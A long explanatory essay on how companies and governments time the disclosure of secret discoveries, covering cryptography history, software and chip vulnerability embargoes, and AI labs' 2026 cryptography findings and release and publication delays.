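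Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, presented an attack called differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, but that small changes to its tables made the cipher much weaker. Their later version against full-strength DES was impractical because it needed the encryptions of about 140 trillion chosen messages. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team had kept the design principles secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

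| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Time to rediscovery | Owner's account made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997, after nearly 28 years |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997, after 24 years |
| Williamson's method | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | December 1997, after nearly 24 years |
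| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994, after about 20 years |

The gaps in the table are measured to the date when the second discoverers published. They knew their results somewhat earlier, so rediscovery took a little less time than the table suggests. The sample also includes only secrets that someone rediscovered and that the original owners later revealed.

The gap was three years in one case and sixteen in the other, probably because more outsiders were looking for the first method. Several academics were working by the mid-1970s on a way for strangers to communicate privately over computer networks, while few people outside the intelligence agencies were trying to break modern ciphers. In both cases the official silence lasted for years after the discovery was public, even though it no longer kept the method from anyone.

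The secrecy harmed outsiders, though. Other designers kept producing ciphers without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir later used it to break FEAL, a cipher that engineers at the Japanese company NTT had introduced in 1987. The secrecy also hurt IBM, which could not answer accusations that it had helped the NSA spy.

### Secrecy orders

IBM agreed to keep its secret, but the US government can also compel secrecy under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent examiners refer applications that might affect national security to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the patent office orders the inventor not to disclose the invention and grants no patent while the order lasts. Orders run for a year at a time and can be renewed indefinitely. Violating an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

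The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that obtains the figures under freedom-of-information law, counted 6,057 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2022. Most cover work that the government paid for, but some cover private inventors' work. In 1978 the patent office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had applied to patent an encryption device. The government lifted it within weeks after a public outcry. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. Davida, a member of the panel, dissented.

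The Act covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent. If a company finds a flaw in an encryption method and never files an application, the patent office has nothing to keep secret. In December 2026 the government reportedly approached AI companies with a request.

### What AI companies found in 2026

Most secure internet connections now use *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a variant of Williamson's method that replaces ordinary numbers with points on a curve. Experts have long expected large quantum computers to break it, and the US standards agency NIST has approved *post-quantum* replacements based on different mathematics.

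On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade. The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

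The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause.

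*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the request. The companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

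The NSA's own position is less clear. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* on 8 December that the agency was pushing back on the reports. DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that it had not said whether it had asked for a pause. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because an agency can deny slowing AI in general and still have asked for one line of research to stop.

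The dates that the companies withheld partly became public. Citing the New York Times, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November. If so, the public learned within one or two months that a discovery existed, and rediscovery took at most two months, and possibly much less, compared with almost three years for GCHQ's shortest lead.

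That comparison rests on unnamed sources, and "reproduced" may not mean that a company found the weakness without any hint that it existed. The companies say they worked separately, but rumours were circulating. Zvi's commentary *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) traces some of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had only predicted that companies were withholding such results. A rumour can therefore alert a competitor without being evidence that anyone has found anything.

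Anthropic's earlier behaviour suggests where it draws the line. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The company published both attacks, neither of which affected any system in use, but kept quiet about the weakness that did. The distinction resembles Green and Long's test because it depends on how much harm others could do with the knowledge before defenders respond. Companies that find software flaws face the same problem, though they can usually repair a program faster than the whole internet can replace its encryption.

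### Whether slowing the research would help

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician, shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues against slowing discovery, but accepts that companies should be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, and that defenders may need time before the details come out. People trust an encryption method because experts have spent years openly trying to break it, so less research would weaken the grounds for trust. And no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

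Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article states, and the AI companies, which cited Goldwasser's argument in their own statement, also have an interest in continuing. The history supports the claim about containment, since four secrets held by some of the world's most careful organisations all came out through other people's work. It gives less support to the claim that delay is useless, because differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for 16 years, during which DES users were protected against an attack that few others could mount.

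A pause could also reduce the danger of theft that VandeHei's sources described, because an attack that nobody has worked out can't be stolen. The benefit depends on whether defenders finish changing their encryption before a rival finds the attack independently. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. DeepSeek estimated in April that it was three to six months behind the leaders. If that gap still holds and DeepSeek looks in the same place, it would make a similar discovery between January and April 2027. Both conditions are uncertain, and most organisations will take longer to change their encryption than two AI companies will. A pause by American companies would not delay a foreign laboratory already working on the problem, and it would leave defenders with less warning of which systems to replace first.

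## Software and chip flaws: how long makers keep vulnerabilities secret

The AI companies that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 had to decide how much to reveal and to whom. People who look for flaws in ordinary software face that decision thousands of times a year and have worked out rules for it. What they find is bad news for the company whose product has the flaw. Buyers don't know which flaws a software maker has heard about, so Dye's model predicts that the maker will not disclose them and that buyers can't penalize it much for its silence.

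### From private report to publication

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a product's design or code that lets an attacker do something its makers never intended. Suppose a picture viewer sets aside 1,000 bytes of memory for each picture's title but never checks the title's length. An attacker sends a picture with a 1,500-byte title. The last 500 bytes spill into neighbouring memory, and if the attacker has chosen them carefully, the computer runs them as instructions.

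In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, usually with a deadline. The maker writes a *patch*, a correction to the program, and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the technical details so others can check the repair and look for similar mistakes. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway. Until publication, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an *embargo*, an agreement to keep it secret.

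The embargo protects users only as long as no attacker finds the flaw independently. The maker has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the repair while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, says that for more than a decade its researchers let makers set the timetable. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019).

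### Whether publicity and rivals speed up repairs

Makers release patches faster once a flaw becomes public, according to a 2010 study by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. They combined records from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, with records from the website SecurityFocus. After allowing for differences such as the severity of the flaw, they estimated that publication multiplied the chance of a maker releasing a missing patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For example, a maker with a steady 1% chance of patching each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

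In the raw data, however, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer, according to a plot of flaws from 2001 to 2003 in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering. A likely reason is that finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and makers repair those first. The conclusion that publicity speeds up repairs therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. They also measured what happened once a flaw was public, which isn't quite the same as the effect of a threat to publish.

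*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a maker patches a flaw faster when more companies have the same flaw. Products from different companies often share code, so one flaw can affect many makers or only a few. The study counted direct competitors separately from companies in other markets, and found that makers patched faster when more companies in either group had the flaw.

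The 2005 conference version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, estimated both effects. Any company that patches first reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one. That threat led makers to patch about 24 days sooner. Competition for the same customers, who can see which supplier is slow, led them to patch 52 days sooner. A maker with 10% higher sales of the product also patched about 2.5 days sooner.

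The finding about sales hints that a bigger firm may take more care, so fierce competition could have drawbacks as well as benefits. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined patches for web browsers, which are free to users and earn their makers money from advertising. From 2007 to 2016, makers patched faster when fewer firms shared the market, though the advantage shrank if one firm became too dominant. Browsers are a single, unusual market, so Jo's result limits the earlier one but does not overturn it.

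### The chip flaws of 2017

A processor guesses what a program will do next and does the work in advance, because always waiting for data from memory would waste a lot of time. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the result away, but any data it fetched stays in its *cache*, a small and very fast memory.

Suppose the digit 7 is stored where an attacker's program has no right to read it. Before the permission check finishes, the program gets the processor to read the digit and fetch the matching item from a list numbered 0 to 9. The processor then detects the violation and cancels the work, but item 7 is still in the cache. The attacker times how long each item takes to load, and item 7 is the fastest.

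This attack, called Meltdown, mainly affected Intel's chips, including nearly all those made since 1995. A related group of attacks, Spectre, tricks other programs into leaking their data. These worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs are used in most phones. The flaws had gone unreported for two decades, yet three teams independently found Meltdown within about a year.

| Date | Who learned |
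|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero tells Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Later in 2017 | Intel tells selected computer makers and cloud companies |
| 2 January 2018 | The technology site The Register breaks the story |
| 3 January 2018 | Google publishes the details; US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, learns of the flaws |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned announcement |

Google would normally have published after 90 days, but agreed to wait because the repairs were complicated. It therefore took about seven months for outsiders to learn that the flaws existed, and they learned the method at the same time. The US government got no advance notice. Some patches were ready on the day of publication, while others took months more.

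### What Congress heard

The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the companies to explain the embargo. Intel (2018) replied on 31 January that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and had intended to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It said nobody appeared to have exploited the flaws, and that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without speeding up repairs. When asked about hospitals and power companies, it argued that most industrial control computers were at low risk because they don't run unfamiliar programs.

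Current and former officials objected that the flaws might have mattered for national security, according to Reuters' *Intel delayed in informing U.S. officials about chip flaws until made public* (2018). The omission looked worse because the companies that did know included the Chinese firms Lenovo and Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Warren in The Verge. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson said this meant the Chinese government had very probably known about the flaws before the U.S. government. He offered no direct evidence, but the worry was reasonable.

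Intel's answer is convincing about repairs, since a government agency could not have redesigned Windows or Linux, but it is weaker about risk. These attacks leave no trace in ordinary log files, so Intel could hardly have known whether anyone had used them. Governments also run sensitive computers, and might have wanted to move some work off shared machines while they waited for repairs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the lawmakers that it had left the chip makers to decide whether to inform officials. Each company could therefore follow normal practice and still no one would tell the government.

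John Thune and Greg Walden, the chairmen of the two congressional committees involved, later asked CERT/CC for improvements. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they complained that late notice to companies that must test patches thoroughly can increase the danger. CERT/CC itself had learned of the flaws only on 3 January.

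### Why Intel and AMD kept the same secret

Intel and AMD launched gigahertz chips within two days of each other in 2000, but in 2017 they together kept the Spectre vulnerability secret for seven months. Neither could gain customers by announcing it, because the announcement would have exposed its own users too. Both also needed Microsoft, Apple, Google and the developers of Linux to change their software before users were safe. Google controlled the date of publication, so neither company had to fear that its rival would stay quiet for longer.

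Under the conditions Arora and colleagues studied, each maker could usually repair its own product, and the first to do so put pressure on the rest. But the chip flaws required joint repairs, which gave the companies a reason to act at the same time.

AMD's and Intel's interests differed over Meltdown because AMD's chips were immune. On 26 December 2017 an AMD engineer proposed exempting those chips from a new Linux protection that would have slowed them down without making them safer. The proposal was public and described the kind of attack AMD's chips could resist, which helped outsiders guess the flaw in Intel's. Programmers had already noticed that Linux developers were rushing through an unusually large change, and The Register reported the flaw a week after the engineer's message.

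### Project Zero's deadline

Google set up Project Zero in 2014. Under its standard rule, a maker had 90 days to release a patch, with up to 14 more if the patch was nearly ready. From 2021, the team waited another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it.

A firm deciding whether to keep a flaw secret weighs the benefit of waiting against the chance that someone else will disclose it first. Project Zero's deadline raises that chance to 100% on a known day. By July 2025, makers had patched 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws under the deadline before Project Zero published them. One maker responded 40% faster than it had seven years earlier. Project Zero had no comparison group, so other improvements in the industry may explain part of the gain, but the contrast with the earlier decade of open-ended waiting is large.

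Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw adds little danger for users, because an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, and anyone able to build a working attack from one published flaw could probably have found another. That argument was sensible when few people had the skill to build attacks.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it would announce a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it but withhold all technical details until later. The announcement would name the maker and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025).

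The trial aimed to reduce delays between companies. After a chip maker repairs its driver software, for example, phone makers still have to put the repair into their own updates. If they know a repair is coming, they can ask for it and prepare. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers."

Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomed the pressure on makers but noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. On 3 November 2026, however, Project Zero listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a repair, and five of them were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The other was Samsung's.

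IBM could announce copper wiring safely because outsiders still had years of factory work to do. Announcing a software flaw is riskier because anyone can search the program for it, and AI has made that search much faster. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents used a rough idea of what a flaw concerned to find it well before the public patch. Project Zero's notices give less detail, since they name only a product. But Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that the gap between knowing that a flaw exists and knowing how to exploit it can shrink to almost nothing.

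### AI and the 90-day embargo

By April 2026, AI-assisted researchers were sending some volunteer projects more reports than they could handle. One maintainer, Stanley (2026), described in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. The Decoder reported that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had arranged an embargo of only five days for a Linux flaw named Dirty Frag. Other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any version of Linux had a patch ready.

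The backlog of unpatched flaws is also growing. Anthropic searches important software for flaws through Project Glasswing, a programme built around one of its most capable models. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws with known patches had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without them had roughly tripled to almost 4,500. Many of the reports were recent, so these figures make the maintainers look slower than they are.

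Reports also take time to check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. When the company began offering automated scans directly to maintainers, they took on some of that checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

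In November 2026 Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines for disclosing flaws. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for a few cases such as flaws already under attack. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed after a patch, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027, and reported that different people were finding the same flaws more often.

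An embargo becomes riskier as attackers become more likely to find the flaw themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attacker finding a given flaw is 2% a month. Over three months, the risk is about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 25%, the three-month risk is 58%, and a patch after one month would reduce it to 25%. But a shorter deadline helps only if the patch comes sooner. If the maker still takes two months, publishing after one gives every attacker the details a month before the patch.

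Project Zero's records show how much faster makers would have to work to meet a shorter deadline. By early November, makers had repaired 57 flaws on its 2026 list, 36 of them within 60 days, including 19 within 30. Those makers had a 90-day limit and might have worked faster under a shorter one. Apple patched two flaws in 20 days but took 62 days to patch others reported on the same day.

Makers warned Google that suddenly shortening its deadlines could lead them to neglect more serious flaws reported by people who set no deadline, or to give up on meeting Google's deadline. Google phased in the shorter limits partly for that reason. Anthropic had trouble enforcing even its old 90-day limit. In November it admitted that some serious flaws had passed the limit without publication, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days.

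## Chatbots from 2017 to 2026: faster products, fewer published methods

Since 2017, competition among chatbot makers has brought products to market sooner, while papers explaining how they work have come later or not at all. A bug hunter who finds a flaw can set a deadline for publishing it, but outsiders can't do the same for an AI company's methods because they don't know what those methods are.

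### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

In June 2017 Google researchers published the design of the *Transformer*, a program for processing language. Earlier programs mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words at once and learns which ones matter to each other. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", it can connect "it" with the trophy. This work can be split among many chips, which made much larger models practical. Google patented the design but has apparently never sued anyone for using it. OpenAI built its GPT models on it (the T stands for Transformer).

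Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. It had demonstrated the model speaking as the planet Pluto, but 9to5Google reported that LaMDA wasn't running in any product. In the announcement, Google warned that such systems could absorb biases, copy hateful speech and repeat misleading information. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of people who had signed up try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

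OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 18 months after Google announced LaMDA. At a staff meeting that December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

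Outsiders suspected a commercial motive too. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* cited a Morgan Stanley analyst who expected investors to keep worrying that language models would take users from Google's search engine. Search advertising brought in more than half of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2022, so the replacement effect was strong for Google. Its executives did not give this as a reason.

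City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* cites a New York Times report that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams onto AI work. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai (2023) announced a chatbot called Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. It ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA and went to selected testers first. Google opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list.

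An answer in Google's launch demonstration contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, so the worry about Google's reputation was well founded. LaMDA still made things up in February 2023, but Google launched it anyway. The main change since 2021 was that a competitor had a popular chatbot.

Google's leaders have since explained the delay differently. In October 2025 Pichai said the chatbot still had "a lot of issues" at the time and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway, NDTV reported. Two months later, in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Sergey Brin (2025) said Google had "messed up" by underinvesting after the Transformer paper. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quoted him as saying the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots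 "say dumb things". Brin's account is more credible because it embarrasses the company, though both men were speaking three years after the event.

### GPT-4's seven months

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, it was holding back a much stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth.

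OpenAI spent much of the wait before GPT-4's release working on the model. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes GPT-4's safer answers to six months of *alignment*, further training that rewards the model for responses people judge helpful and safe. Some people used GPT-4 before they knew it existed, because Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February and confirmed only on 14 March that it ran on GPT-4.

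In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion weights, and the mixture of text it was trained on. For GPT-4 it disclosed neither, and it also withheld the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the week GPT-4 was released that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

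The report did contain one valuable fact for competitors. OpenAI had predicted how well GPT-4 would learn to predict text by extrapolating from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing. A rival could conclude that the result of a very expensive training run can be forecast before paying for it. OpenAI printed the graph but set GPT-4's computing to 1 on its scale, so readers could not tell how much the company had used. Like IBM with its copper chips, OpenAI revealed that a method worked but withheld the details needed to copy it.

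### A six-month wait for papers

Google began launching products sooner and publishing less research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. The report drew on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the laboratory considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

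Nolan (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules also made it harder to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to wider research.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best models that anyone can download and the best private ones at about four months. By the time DeepMind publishes a method after six months, competitors may therefore have found it, or something as good, for themselves.

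Secrecy may also drive researchers away, which the holding condition doesn't account for. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI hiring, told Nolan that DeepMind's staffing had worsened while it tightened its publication rules. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two. Current and former staff also blamed low morale, rivals' pay and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which publishes very little about how it trains its models. Many of the departing researchers were evidently not looking for an employer that published more.

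### What DeepSeek gained by publishing

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, but OpenAI did not explain how it trained the model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the model's weights and published a paper on its training.

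DeepSeek had started with a model already trained on text and given it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and the training program adjusted its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Over many rounds the model began writing longer solutions and going back to correct its own mistakes. DeepSeek had worked out this method for building reasoning models independently, and outsiders learned it from DeepSeek, much as academics had published the encryption methods that GCHQ kept secret.

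A company that trails the leaders loses less by publishing, because its strongest rivals have little to learn from it. It also gains more, because software developers build products on models they can run themselves, and foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run its model on their own computers. A free model pushes down the price the leaders can charge. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that keeping a technology closed gives only temporary protection and that openness attracts talented staff.

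The rankings fit this explanation. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. Trailing companies are not always open, however. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship (Stanford University, 2025), and the French developer Mistral kept the weights of its Medium 3 model private. Mozilla also found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with a full account of its training data.

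### Distillation as a reason to limit access

A developer can lose some of its lead by letting rivals use its model. A rival can distill the model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies. These replies can be better teaching material than ordinary text, because a strong model can write out every step of the solution to a hard problem, while a textbook may give only the answer. The rival gets examples of successful reasoning without paying to discover them, though its model usually ends up weaker than the original.

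DeepSeek showed how well this works by distilling its own model, R1. It used about 800,000 examples to improve six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. R1's licence lets others distil it too.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this with o1 by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic similarly accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't check their evidence.

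A hypothetical example shows how distillation changes the decision to release. Suppose rivals would need eight months after a model's completion to match it on their own, but only three months after its release if they can distill it. A developer that releases at once sells the model for three months before rivals match it. If it waits five months, rivals match the model in month eight, so it still has a three-month lead on the market. The wait gives it five months of private use and only delays its income. Without distillation, the same wait would cut its lead on the market from eight months to three.

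A developer can also limit copying while still selling its model. It can hide the model's reasoning, ban customers from training competing models, verify their identities, or sell a smaller version. These measures cost less than giving up sales altogether, so distillation is a stronger reason to restrict access than to keep a model off the market.

### What companies disclose about their models

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a group from Stanford and other universities, tried to measure how much AI companies reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, such as whether the company had disclosed how much computing power it used for the final training run. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled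 the rest from public information.

The table gives the share of questions in each category that a company answered adequately. The models are Anthropic's Claude 4, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

| Category | Average of 13 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and makeup of the training data | 15% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing used | 26% | 0% | 44% | 11% | 0% |
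| Size and design of the model | 38% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| How the company releases the model | 69% | 75% | 63% | 88% | 63% |
| Rules for users | 69% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its model than the three American companies did, but much less about risk than Anthropic or OpenAI did, so a regulator relying on its papers would learn little about what could go wrong.

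Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None stated how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which would show whether the model had already seen the answers. Like Milgrom's salesman, the companies choose which results to report.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, and Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread in scores that individual companies' choices matter more than industry-wide pressures. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs, so the leading developers had little to learn from it. The researchers also found that the developers thought to use the most computing disclosed the least about it, as a theory based on disclosure costs would predict.

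Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the new ones were often stricter. The behavior of individual companies is better evidence of growing secrecy. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of invited companies willing to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%. Google's rush to release Gemini 2.5 directly delayed disclosure. It published the model's safety documents well after putting the model on the market, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments.

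### Why frequent releases don't show short delays

The best-documented count of releases, *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), appeared in a personal newsletter. It lists 67 flagship models that seven developers launched between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026, and Segreto checked the dates against the companies' announcements. Deciding what counts as a flagship takes some judgement, but the list has clear rules. For example, it excludes image and video models and counts models launched together as one.

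| Period | Releases | Average days between releases, all seven | Anthropic alone | OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2023 | 8 | 38 | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 | 55 | 52 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 23 | 8 | 29 | 35 |

Part of the acceleration comes from having more companies. If seven developers each launch a model every eight weeks at evenly spaced times, customers get a new one every eight days, though no single company has sped up. Developers also now sell partial upgrades as they go instead of saving their improvements for one big launch, a change that Segreto points out they can make only once.

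The individual figures for Anthropic and OpenAI show that both have been releasing models more often, but they don't measure how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it. A developer that finishes a model every month and keeps each for a year before selling it would still launch one every month. Another developer could launch a small improvement each month while keeping a much better model for its own staff. Both would have the same release count as a developer that finishes a model every month and sells it that day.

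Segreto argues that a developer that slows down loses business customers within three months, but gives no figures. Google's experience in 2026 is a fair test. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July, as Fortune (2026) reported. By August its models were behind the American leaders. The delay is not a sign of secrecy, because Google wanted to sell the model and could not get it ready. By November Google had caught up enough that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to overtake its Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Companies trading the lead every few weeks still held some models back. OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users that same week, and Anthropic had withheld a model for safety reasons in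 April.

### How long from training to release

Measuring the delay directly requires knowing when a developer finished training, which companies rarely publish. GPT-4's seven months is the firmest figure. The other well-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic released two versions under that name in 2024, so the delay was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one.

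"Training" is also ambiguous, since it may mean only the first long stage or include the later ones. If it includes the six months of alignment, OpenAI held the finished GPT-4 for about one month instead of seven. Two models from two companies are too few to establish a typical delay or a trend, and both date from before 2025.

A constant release delay can also hide a growing gap between the models a developer has and the ones its customers can use. If models start improving twice as fast, a developer that still waits six months to release them will be ahead of its customers by what used to be a year's progress.

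| Case | Existence | Use | Method | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
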